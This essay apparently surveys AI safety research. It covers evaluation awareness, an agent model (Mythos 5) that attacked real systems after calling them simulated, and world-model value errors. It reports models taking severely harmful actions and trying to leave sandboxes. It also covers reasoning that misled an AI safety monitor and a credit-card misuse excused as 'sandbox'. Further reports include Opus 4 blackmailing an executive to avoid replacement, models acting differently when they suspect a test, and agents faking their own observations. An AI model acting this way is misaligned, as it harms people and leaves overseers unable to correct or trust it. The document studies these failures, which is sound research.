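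Another of their results is harder to explain away. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, even though what it had observed in the meantime mostly pointed the other way. A second model, shown only those observations, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for one in a single run. These replays were themselves simulated, and Mythos 5 could have noticed this, but its reasoning in only 9% of them raised the possibility that its results were simulated.

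### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It said the models had been told they were offline and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It noted as a hopeful sign that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

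By September the company thought it had been too confident about what the models believed. It had relied on their written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation, but a model's conclusions may depend on influences that its written reasoning doesn't mention. The experiments then showed that Mythos 5 could recognize most of the evidence when it saw it separately, that its answers varied with who would read them, and that signs of reality changed what it wrote more than what it did. The hopeful example was also lucky, since the research model rarely stopped when the researchers replayed the same moment.

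Anthropic now claims that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, but it hasn't adopted the opposite of its July claim. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The new claim doesn't depend on resolving that disagreement.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to review records for reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the explanation that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

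### Honest error, motivated reasoning or indifference

The models may have made an honest mistake. The prompts were false, and the models had little experience of real systems because much of their training took place in simulated ones. During that training, Mythos 5 occasionally excused bad behaviour by saying that its surroundings were fake. In one case, it paid with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Anthropic found reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour with this kind of excuse in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Since the surroundings were in fact fake, training could have taught the model both to expect simulations and to treat them as permission to behave badly.

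Honest error explains much of what the research model did. It ran tests, some of its evidence really was odd, and it admitted its bias when asked. Error also explains why plainly telling Mythos 5 the truth stopped it from carrying out its original plan. But error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged harm twice as often in private, or why it lowered its estimate when somebody asked why it was continuing. Mythos 5 was also able to make the distinction, which Schnider's confabulating patients seem unable to do.

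Motivated reasoning fits these facts better. In a model, this means being more likely to reach a conclusion if it allows the task to continue, which needn't involve feelings or a hidden plan. The research model's readiness to quit when it was allowed to is good evidence that pressure to finish was distorting its judgement. The shift in Mythos 5's answers towards simulation as it became more committed to its attack is also good evidence of such distortion, although momentum could produce the same shift without a bias towards finishing.

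Mythos 5 seems to have cared somewhat about whether its environment was real, but required near certainty before it would stop. The evidence for indifference is that it hardly changed its behaviour when the environment became more likely to be real, and that five times in its reasoning it met signs of a real internet and noted that its next step would work either way. But it was not considering a harmful action at any of those points, and after learning that the registry was real, it looked for a simulated one, which an indifferent model would have had no reason to do.

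The most likely explanation for what Mythos 5 did combines a false premise, a bias towards whatever let it finish, and far too high a standard for stopping. Correcting the bias alone might not have been enough. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all averaged about 4.5 or more, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Yet the Opus models took severely harmful actions much less often in a simulated version of Mythos 5's exercise.

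### Training causes and newer models

Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusions let them complete tasks. If so, biased reasoning should become more common during training, but mild forms fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of Mythos 5's training episodes. This counts against the idea, though not decisively, because the mild forms may have little to do with the severe one.

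Anthropic's choice of training tasks probably contributed. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It instead released a version trained without these tasks, because staff found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now calls removing them a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on the biased-reasoning test, while the released model averaged 4.1.

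To see how other models would behave, the researchers built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. They also gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that were impossible to finish without trying to get out of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
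| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. In the security exercise, however, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement there is mostly because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Their biased-reasoning scores, about 1.7 and 1.6, improved more clearly on those of the older models. Mythos 5.1 also recognized most readily that the systems in the original records were real.

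Independent evidence is still limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff, but no findings seem to be public yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report.

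AISI's results for newer models look more encouraging. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, which could explain some of their restraint. The harmful actions are also hard to interpret, because in Anthropic's exercises Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

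## How models act when they think a situation is a test

Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the internet around it was simulated. A model that concludes the same thing during a safety test is usually right, but if it then acts differently, the test no longer shows how it would behave in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, has already limited what evaluators can report. According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 remarked on the test so often in a set of blackmail, murder and fraud simulations that the company didn't trust the results to represent real emergencies and did not report them fully. *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation* (Abdelnabi) reports that in early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for much the same reason.

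### Counting remarks and asking outright

Researchers can count how often a model says, without being asked, that it suspects a test. To measure how well it can recognize tests when it tries, they can show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). In their scenarios, a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the users and wrote the assistant's tool outputs. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

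Researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but some models mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. The figures include even passing remarks, and models often went on to treat the scenario as real.

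The researchers collected transcripts of their own institute's use of Claude Code, simulated the same tasks, and asked models directly which transcripts were simulated. When models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that open models' suspicions depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

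Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion needn't invalidate a test, because the same task would make the model suspicious in real use too. That is fair, but a model that is suspicious in real use could mistake a genuine emergency for a test simply because emergencies are rare.

A model may also represent its situation as a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then tested it on benchmark questions and real users' requests. When a real request was paired with a benchmark question, the probe at the best layer gave the real request the more "real" score at least 70% of the time in all six open models, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of the models' answers showed no sign of suspicion.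 The probe's scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to voice suspicion, and in most of the models they were no better at this than a random direction. The probe may partly be detecting the difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary requests.

Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily stop it from acting differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code with more type annotations in tests than in real use. When the researchers resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing, the model still used annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

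### Claude Opus 4 and the executive

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported an experiment in which a model managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. One version of the prompt also instructed the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs of this version, Claude Opus 4 called the situation real in 21.4%, called it an evaluation in 64.8%, and reached no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

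Among runs in which the model said whether it thought the situation was real or a test, the overall blackmail rate was 18.6%, about a third of the rate when it called the situation real. If the stated judgment caused the difference, the test understates the danger.

But the experiment shows only a correlation, because Opus 4 decided for itself whether the situation was a test. In some runs, dwelling on the oddness of the emails might have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In others, the model might already have been heading towards blackmail and then reached the verdict that made sense of it. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its actions.

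Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) describe such a mismatch in *Value Leakage*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and added that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The model repeatedly said it would ignore the bet and answer honestly, while it revised its estimate from 54 million down to 36 million.

The added notice had a causal effect, since the researchers controlled whether it was there. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With it, the rate can't have been above 30%, even if every run without a verdict ended in blackmail. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, which also complicated the research on imagination inflation. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to get more blackmail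 from Opus 4 and one other model, so almost any later change might have reduced it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in research on misaligned models in *Propensity Inference*. But regression to the mean doesn't explain the gap between 55.1% and 6.5%, because both figures come from the same prompt.

### Suppressing the representation of "fake"

To test whether a model's representation of its situation affects its behavior, researchers have to change that representation without changing the situation itself. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes such an experiment. The researchers first found that, over the course of training, signals for fake, suspicious or fictional content grew stronger in the model's activations on misalignment tests. They then collected 14 directions that might represent this kind of content. One was the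 difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". To suppress a direction, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations at every token.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned testing, unaltered | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, "fake" directions suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
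| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less, but only some made it behave worse. Suppressing ten random features of similar size produced no misaligned actions, so the worse behaviour wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model. The 9% rate of misaligned actions was the worst result among the 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had chosen to produce a visible effect. It was still slightly lower than the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of these scenarios. Suspicion of a test therefore seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour.

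In longer simulated conversations, the altered model misbehaved mostly by going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and it did not pursue aims of its own. In one conversation, it trained a program on customer data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was violating the policy.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) got less uniform results with three open models. They trained probes to find a direction separating passages of reasoning that mentioned testing from passages that didn't, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. They then gave the models two versions of each harmful request, such as forging a transcript from Stanford or from "Test University". The table gives Abdelnabi's figures for how often each model complied.

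| Model and target | Unedited | Edited to suspect tests more | Edited to suspect tests less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, real target | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ, invented target | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3, real target | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3, invented target | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen, real target | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen, invented target | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

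QwQ, Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 all complied more often when the target was invented. But QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when they were more suspicious of a test, while Qwen3 did much more harm when the edit reduced its suspicion. Qwen3's compliance also rose slightly when the edit increased its suspicion, so some of the change may come from editing the model at all, regardless of the effect on suspicion.

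In the table, more suspicion makes QwQ less safe, but a correlation in the unedited model misleadingly suggests the opposite. On another set of harmful requests, the unedited model complied in 16.4% of cases where its reasoning mentioned testing and 38.8% where it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that aroused suspicion were more harmful, so the model would have refused them anyway.

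Evidence from newer models is also mixed. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and at AISI found that newer open models mention testing more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing much more than its predecessors, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Three readings of the gap

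Suppose a model can do something harmful that advances one of its aims, such as finishing a task or avoiding replacement. Let $B$ be the weight it gives to that advantage and $C$ the weight it gives to the harm. If it thinks the situation is real, it does the harmful thing when $B>C$. Thinking the situation is a test could change this in at least three ways.

A model that thinks it is in a test might apply its values only to what it takes as real, in which case both $B$ and $C$ fall to zero. A fictional executive can neither be hurt nor replace the model, so the model has no reason to blackmail him. Alternatively, the model might treat fictional harm as no harm but still pursue its aim. Then only $C$ falls to zero, and we would expect the model to do more harm in tests than in reality. Or it might do whatever it expects an examiner to want, in which case neither weight matters much.

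If Opus 4 had dismissed fictional harm but kept its aim, it should have blackmailed more often in the runs it called an evaluation, and it didn't. Its results fit the other two readings: it may have cared about its own survival, which a pretend shutdown didn't threaten, or it may have wanted to please an examiner, for which good behaviour was the obvious way. QwQ's results suggest a model that keeps its aim and disregards the harm, as do the 2026 security exercises, in which Mythos 5 pursued its task against targets it had called simulated. Abdelnabi, however, describes QwQ's extra compliance as pleasing the examiner, on the assumption that someone who sets an exercise wants it done.

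This flexibility is a weakness of the examiner reading. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, use that reading to explain bad behaviour, arguing that models may act misaligned because safety researchers find that interesting. Even when told they were in real use, models classed the interaction as an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, and more often when the request read like a researcher's writing. A schemer that suspected a test should hide its misalignment, so Baek and colleagues conclude that scheming alone can't explain why models misbehave in such settings. But they measured suspicion with programming questions that gave the models no opportunity to scheme, and a model may be less suspicious elsewhere.

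Baek and colleagues also recorded the activations of a small model as it processed transcripts of another model behaving differently when monitored. Under monitoring, activations rose more for features related to ratings than for features related to getting caught. The difference was small, and concern about ratings is also consistent with scheming, because a low rating could, according to one of the transcripts, lead to the model being modified. They accept that their results don't rule out scheming.

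Anthropic's milder explanation for Sonnet 4.5 is that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, without any wish to please or deceive. This explanation fits the altered model's tendency to go along with bad instructions. It is close to the examiner reading, but it predicts that reminding the model of those principles in real use would work just as well.

To separate the readings, researchers would need to vary the advantage $B$, the reality of the harm and the examiner's apparent wishes independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied 12 other features of a scenario, such as a threat to the model or irrelevant filler text, one at a time across 23 models. If a larger advantage led to more harm in situations the model took as fictional, the model would be keeping its aim and dismissing the harm. If the advantage mattered only in situations it took as real, its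 values would apply only to reality. If behaviour reversed whenever the examiner seemed to want the opposite, with everything else the same, that would support the examiner reading.

We can't use Abdelnabi and Salem's edits to make these distinctions because the edits changed both how often models remarked on being tested and how often they remarked that the scenario was unreal. In QwQ, one edit raised the first rate from 17.7% to 57.9% and the second from 32.0% to 71.2%.

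### Why a novelist may write a murder

A model can reasonably behave differently in fiction and in reality. One that refused to help a novelist write a murder would be a poor co-author. A forged transcript from the invented "Test University" can't get anyone a job, though Abdelnabi and Salem argue that models should treat harmful requests consistently. QwQ complied with 36.2% of requests involving real targets and 69.7% of those involving invented ones, and the first figure is more worrying. A model whose values work as intended should care less about a simulated flood than a real one.

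This defence applies only to harm that stays inside the fiction. In another of Abdelnabi and Salem's requests, a user asks for a false post about vaccines for a forum with an obviously invented address. The post would mislead people just as well on a real forum, so the invented address doesn't make it harmless.

The novelist also knows she is writing a novel, because she decided to. An agent usually has to infer that its situation is fictional, and it can be wrong.

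## Agents that learn from imagined experience

Some AI agents never have to infer which of their experiences are imagined, because their own programs generate the imagined ones and keep track of them. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and gradually learn which actions bring the most reward. A robot that learned only from real attempts would need a great many, and would break things in the process. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model that predicts what each action leads to, and uses those predictions to practise.

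The classic design is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent repeats three steps:

1. It acts in the real environment and updates its estimate of how good that action was.
2. It trains its world model on the result.
3. It picks a state it has visited before, has the model predict the result of an action there, and updates its estimates as though that result had happened.

Real and imagined results go through the same formula. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes the update

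$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves with each update, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent updates before it knows the final outcome, judging the action partly by its existing estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate spreads to the state before it.

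### A false value from inside a wall

A robot in the flooded school has to reach a pump five moves to the east. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, moving east is worth $0.9^4=0.656$. There is a solid wall immediately to the west, so trying to move that way leaves the robot where it is and is worth $0.9^5=0.590$. The robot has already learned both values correctly.

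Its world model has a small fault. Moving west has nearly always taken the robot one cell west, so the model predicts that doing so here will put it inside the wall. The robot has never been there, and the value of that cell is still 1, the number the programmer gave every cell at the start. With $\alpha=0.5$, one imagined move west changes the estimate to

$$0.590+0.5\,[\,0+0.9\times1-0.590\,]=0.745$$

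The wall now looks better than the pump, so the robot drives into it. The real bump lowers the estimate to 0.708, which is still too high, and the next imagined move raises it to 0.804. If real and imagined moves alternate and the model stays the same, the estimate settles between about 0.81 and 0.86, and the robot never leaves for the pump. The error also spreads to the next cell along, where the estimated value of going back towards the wall rises to as much as 0.77, compared with 0.729 for going on to the pump. Real experience can't correct the value of the cell inside the wall, because the robot can't get in.

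### Which imagined updates do the damage

In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020), Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues built a larger version of this trap called Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border. The agent can't enter the border, but its world model predicts that it can. All value estimates start at 1. The researchers compared agents that imagine forwards, predicting where an action would lead, with agents that imagine backwards, predicting which earlier state and action could have led to the present one.

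| How the agent imagines | Do real states learn from imagined ones? | Borderworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards, updating over one step | Yes | Failed |
| Forwards, updating over several steps | Yes | Failed |
| Backwards, updating over one step, then imagining further back | Yes, when the imagined path re-enters the grid | Failed |
| Backwards, one step only | No | Succeeded |
| Backwards, updating over several steps | No | Succeeded |

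An agent that imagines backwards may still invent a cell inside the border. An impossible state like this does harm when it supplies a value to a real state. In the two successful methods, the invented cell instead receives its value from a real one, so any mistake ends up in a cell the agent never visits.

The researchers had built the fault into Borderworld on purpose, so they also ran three standard tests with world models learned from data. In two of them, all three methods that failed in Borderworld did worse than an agent with no world model. In the third, a pole-balancing task, two of the three did better than that agent. These tests are weaker evidence about false values than Borderworld is, because the researchers didn't measure false values directly and because updating backwards over several steps also spreads information about a reward faster.

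Retraining the world model while the agent acts didn't reliably remove the problem. When the agent overvalues a place because its model is wrong there, it is drawn to that place and can collect data to correct the model, but when it undervalues a place, it stays away and may never discover the error.

### The game in which monsters stopped shooting

An agent that practises only in its world model gets no feedback from the real environment during practice. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way to play a version of the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. A very small controller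 then learned to survive inside these predictions, without playing the real game.

In early runs the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick exists in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It learned by a trial-and-error search over whole games, without the update formula above, so the fault lay in the model's predictions and not in the values of particular states. (Some agents may prefer false inputs even in the real world, but this one had no other world to practise in.)

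Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with a nearly perfect score in the model had learned nothing useful, since it did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. A controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored much lower in the model, but in the real game it comfortably passed the 750 needed to count as solving it.

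Raising the temperature, which makes the model's predictions more random, helped in two ways. First, it brought the fireballs back. The model assigns probabilities to several possible next moments, and at low temperature it almost never produced one in which a monster fires. The controller had nothing to dodge whatever it did, so its low real score at 0.10 is poor evidence of cheating. Second, the added randomness made tricks unreliable, because a trick that depends on one particular mistake in the model fails when the predictions vary, while dodging still works. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature, 1.15, required testing in the real game, because scores in the model only fall as the temperature rises.

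### Shorter imaginings and regular checks

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, an agent that learned over 150 tasks with the same settings. It starts each imagined run from a real situation it has recorded and stops after 16 steps, so errors have little time to build up. A network called the critic estimates the rewards that would come later, and it learns from both recorded real experience and imagined runs. The developers started the critic's estimates at zero to speed up early learning, but this would also have helped the robot, whose trouble began with a starting value of 1.

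Dreamer 3 still learns the values of real states from imagined ones. Its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away keeps about 95% of its value, and the critic's estimate for the last imagined state can matter a great deal.

Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), returned to practising entirely in imagination, with a far better model. It learned the game *Minecraft* from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its imagined runs also start from real recordings, and a penalty keeps its policy (its rule for choosing actions) close to one that imitates the human players. This makes the agent less likely to reach situations the model wasn't trained on. At this stage, the developers also left a selection of successful play out of the world model's training data so that its imagined runs wouldn't succeed too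 easily. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%. Practice in imagination improved on imitation alone, especially for the harder items.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one common learning method, more imagined runs average out random errors in the rewards but not a consistent bias. It also shows that reward errors of at most $\varepsilon$ each can change the estimated total reward by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With Dreamer's $\gamma$, a bias of 0.01 at every step could add up to about 3.3.

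*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) shows how hard such a bias is to notice from imagined games alone. A policy practised in imagined games of 1,400 steps, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. In some runs, it improved until it won about half of its real test games, then fell to at most 8 wins in 60 within four to six updates. Its imagined rewards hardly tracked the collapse (a correlation of 0.23). The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model gave too much reward for playing safely and the training penalised deaths.

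The world model predicted the right number of fallen towers on the games it was trained on, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. Retraining it on the policy's newest real games brought this down to 1.16 times. Kieto also dropped the penalty for deaths and kept the policy close to whichever earlier version had won the most real games. The policy's win rate in real games from one side of the map rose from 34% to 70%. That doesn't make it a strong player, because its opponent wins every game from that side when it plays itself. In a separate comparison that kept the training recipe the same, the retrained world model alone raised the win rate by about 9 percentage points.

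Some robotics researchers use a similar loop. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that feeds a robot policy's latest runs back into its world model, because a changed policy visits the states where an unchanged model is most often wrong.

### A complete record of what was imagined

All these programs can distinguish imagined experience from real experience with certainty. In Dyna, separate lines of code handle the two. Aminmansour and colleagues' agents also store how many times the model has extended each imagined path. The robot still drives into the wall despite having such a record. People have no such record, which is why imagination inflation is possible.

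The record doesn't protect the robot because real and imagined experience change the same number. The stored value of 0.745 doesn't show that 0.155 of it came from a place that doesn't exist. A Dyna agent distinguishes perfectly between real and imagined experience but still learns from what it imagines as if it had observed it. Gershman expected this of a brain with a faulty discriminator.

Practice in imagination is useful only if something learned from it affects what the agent does in reality, so the agent can't simply keep imagined experience separate, as Cosmides and Tooby's account might suggest it could. The program therefore has to use the record to control what imagined experience can affect. The successful agents in Borderworld took values only from real states, and Kieto used only real games to choose which policy to keep. Dreamer 3 trains its critic on both real and imagined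 experience, but gives real experience less than a third of the weight of imagined experience.

### When guesses and observations share one text

A language agent's notes, guesses and observations are all part of the same stream of text. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, but notes that a language model's policy and world model are the same network. Developers therefore can't repair the world model while holding the policy fixed, which is how Kieto measured the benefit of a better world model.

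Suppose the agent that runs the town's sluice gates reads a gauge at 2.1 metres and writes a note that gate 3 is probably shut. The software around it tracks which line came from the gauge and may mark it, but to the agent that mark is just more text. If its next summary drops the "probably", the guess can influence its actions as much as the reading does. This isn't a value update, because the agent's weights haven't changed, but the error again comes from how the agent uses something it imagined.

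The software could keep the gauge readings in a separate record that the agent can't rewrite. Judging by the robot, the record would also have to limit what the agent could do. For example, the software might refuse to open gate 4 until a sensor, rather than a note, showed that gate 3 was shut. This would work even if the agent had lost track of its own guess. The software would still accept a false reading from a broken sensor, because the rule checks only where a reading came from.

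## Aiming an agent's values at events rather than at their images

The designers of the gate agent could write a rule against every mistake they foresee, such as opening gate 4 because of a note, but they would rather have an agent that wants the town to stay dry. Value targeting means making an agent's values attach to one intended concept in its learned world model. Here that concept is the town being dry, but the values could instead attach to something close to it, such as a camera image of a dry street or the operator being pleased.

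A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the actions it expects to score highest. Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed up to time $t$, including its observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ and latest reward $r_t$. Let $q$ be its learned world model, $z$ a possible state of the world, and $U(z)$ the value of that state.

| What the agent values | Utility function | What would satisfy it |
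| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward signal | $u(h)=r_t$ | A high number, whoever or whatever sends it |
| Its observations | $u(h)=g(o_1,\dots,o_t)$ | A camera image of dry streets |
| The inferred state of the world | $u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,U(z)$ | Streets that are dry, as far as the agent can tell |

Suppose the camera shows dry streets, and the operators, who see the same image, send the full reward of 1. Then a resident phones to say there is water in her kitchen, and the agent thinks she is 70% likely to be right. If a dry town is worth 1 and a wet one 0, an agent that values reward or the camera image still rates the situation at 1. An agent that values the state of the town rates it at 0.3, so only that agent has a reason to shut a gate.

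### Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks what four idealised agents would do with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent change the world's observations before receiving them. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that is a program $d$ for the box. When the world produces an observation $o^e$, the agent receives $o=d(o^e)$. The box stands for any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

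The reinforcement-learning agent values only its reward, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Working honestly is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, on the generous assumption that honest work earns full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

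$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent earns 0.8 on average by keeping the town dry, it will stop doing so once it is about 83% sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the goal is a low reading on the river gauge, and pumping takes ten steps while faking the reading with the box takes one. Faking then has the higher expected utility if the box has more than a $2^{-9}$ (about 0.2%) chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly guessing its next observation, so it sets the box to produce something easy to guess.

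The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It can't learn anything new about the world behind the box from its own program, so it doesn't use the box consistently. Valuing observations therefore doesn't always lead to self-delusion, since this agent's utility function also depends only on its history. But the agent would be a poor choice for the town, because it might open all the gates to find out what would happen.

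Ring and Orseau argue for most of this rather than prove it. They add that some agents lose more contact with the world than others. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only its reward and can keep observing everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents stop observing the world. In a simple case where the environment can also damage the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. A reinforcement-learning gate agent might therefore still guard carefully against floods that threatened its own server room.

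### Computing value from the learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the agent should infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations and then compute utility from that model, as in the last row of the table.

In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that holds its position for four time steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's present position. While it watches the switch, it can be sure of three steps in every four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. It also has a delusion box that can make the switch appear to be in any position without moving it. With the box on, the agent loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In his other example, the agent has to infer the variable it cares about from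 two others, and again it does better with the box off.

So this agent gains nothing from a false observation and loses information. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that if the world were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned how it works would no longer need to watch it. The agent also needs a good model, because a bad model can be fatal even without a delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

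The harder problem is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only supply a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", which the agent must later match to something in its model. Hibbard allows the specification to include descriptions, sounds and images. If the designers supply photographs of John Smith looking healthy, the agent could match the specification to the man or to photographs of him.

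### The camera is part of the world

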